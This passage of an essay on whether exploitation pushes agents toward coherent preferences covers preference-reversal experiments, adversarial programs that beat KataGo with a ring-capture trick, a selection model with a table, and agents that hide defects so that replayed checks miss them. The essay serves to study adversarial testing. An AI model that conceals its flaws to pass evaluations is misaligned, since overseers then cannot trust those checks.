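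Loomes and colleagues have a less flattering explanation for this improvement. People tend to move their prices towards earlier market prices, which are low in this type of auction, and prices for long shots have further to fall. Whatever the cause, an adversary that had to guess the direction of each error would have earned less by the end, but one that could see each person's prices and choices first would still have found plenty to exploit. In *Preference Reversals*, Berg, Dickhaut and Rietz re-analyse older experiments and reach a compatible result. When people have a financial incentive to reveal their true preferences, a model of stable preferences with random errors fits their behaviour as well as any model could.

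### Go programs and their defences

Go programs provide a test of repairs in AI, although their weaknesses are errors of judgement rather than conflicting preferences. In 2022 researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any human. Amateurs could beat the new program, but it won most of its games against KataGo.

The attacker first won by getting KataGo to end the game too early under the scoring rules in use. When the researchers blocked this trick, further training produced a different one. The attacker let KataGo build a large ring of stones and then surrounded it. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. A strong amateur learned the method and beat top programs without a computer's help.

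KataGo became strong by playing an enormous number of games against itself. Its weakness survived because its opponent had the same blind spot and so never exploited it. This is a clear case of Yudkowsky's exception for optimisation that overlooks a particular defect.

KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. Researchers also tried repeatedly training a program against new attackers and using a different type of neural network. In results published in 2024, some of these defences worked well against the original attack, but none worked against attackers trained specifically against the defended program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations on the same ring trick, though at least one worked differently.

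The programs seem to have learned to recognise the examples they trained on without learning the general principle that a ring of stones can be captured. People who had lost money on one pair of bets generalised better when they met another pair. But they could use a simple rule, and there may be no equally simple rule that would protect a Go program from every version of the trick.

### Who survives when losses decide

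Losses can also change the makeup of a population in which no individual learns. Suppose a third of agents have predictable cycles, a third choose at random and a third are coherent. Every agent earns $10 a round from useful work. An adversary takes $3 a round from each agent with a cycle, an average of $0.50 from each random agent and nothing from the coherent ones. Each group then grows in proportion to what its members keep.

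After n rounds, the sizes of the three groups are in the ratio 0.7ⁿ : 0.95ⁿ : 1. If the adversary can't profit from noise, the ratio is 0.7ⁿ : 1 : 1.

| Rounds | Adversary profits from noise: cyclic, random, coherent | Adversary can't profit from noise: cyclic, random, coherent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 5 | 9%, 40%, 51% | 8%, 46%, 46% |
| 10 | 2%, 37%, 61% | 1%, 49%, 49% |
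| 50 | 0%, 7%, 93% | 0%, 50%, 50% |
| 100 | 0%, 1%, 99% | 0%, 50%, 50% |

The agents with cycles disappear quickly in both cases. Whether the random agents also disappear depends only on whether the adversary can profit from noise. Even when it can, the random agents' share of the population grows for the first five rounds because they replace the agents with cycles. Someone who studied the population at that point might wrongly conclude that random choice was a successful strategy.

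The example assumes that coherence is free. If coherent agents had to spend $0.60 a round on checking their decisions, they would keep $9.40 while the random agents kept $9.50. After 100 rounds, 74 per cent of the population would be random and 26 per cent coherent, even though the adversary was still profiting from noise. When the adversary can't profit from noise, any cost at all is enough to give the random agents the advantage. (The example also leaves out risk, which let the noise traders in financial markets earn more than better-informed investors.)

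### Hiding the defect

In this example, an agent with a predictable cycle can cut its losses from $3 to $0.50 a round by choosing at random, which is five sixths of what it would save by becoming coherent. If randomness is easier to reach than coherence, whether through learning, redesign or chance variation, it will probably spread first. If the adversary can't profit from random choices, nothing then pushes the population further towards coherence.

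Concealment can work even better, because an agent whose cycle stays hidden for all 100 rounds keeps as much money as a coherent one, and selection then favours neither. Once the adversary finds the cycle, however, the agent loses $3 in every later round. If the search takes at least 86 rounds, a group of these agents will still be larger after 100 rounds than a group of random agents that started at the same size. Selection therefore favours concealment only if the search is slow or the adversary rarely comes back.

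Grace suggests in a footnote that evolution may have favoured behaviour that looks incoherent, because social animals may benefit from hypocrisy. Someone who praises generosity but keeps their money may have consistent preferences. An observer could also mistake deliberate randomness in matching pennies for incoherence.

People also protect themselves by refusing to deal. Loomes and colleagues suggest that most people avoid confidence tricks through a simple habit, such as ignoring unsolicited offers, rather than through consistent preferences. The habit protects them from adversaries who make such offers, but their preferences remain inconsistent, and an adversary who finds another way to make the offer could still exploit them.

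An agent that has stopped losing money may therefore have become coherent, become random, hidden its defect or stopped trading. Repeating the trades that used to exploit it won't distinguish between these possibilities. When the Go researchers replayed the original attack, some of the defences looked successful, and only attackers trained afresh against the repaired programs exposed the remaining flaws. Checking a repaired agent likewise requires an adversary that can look for new trades after the repair.
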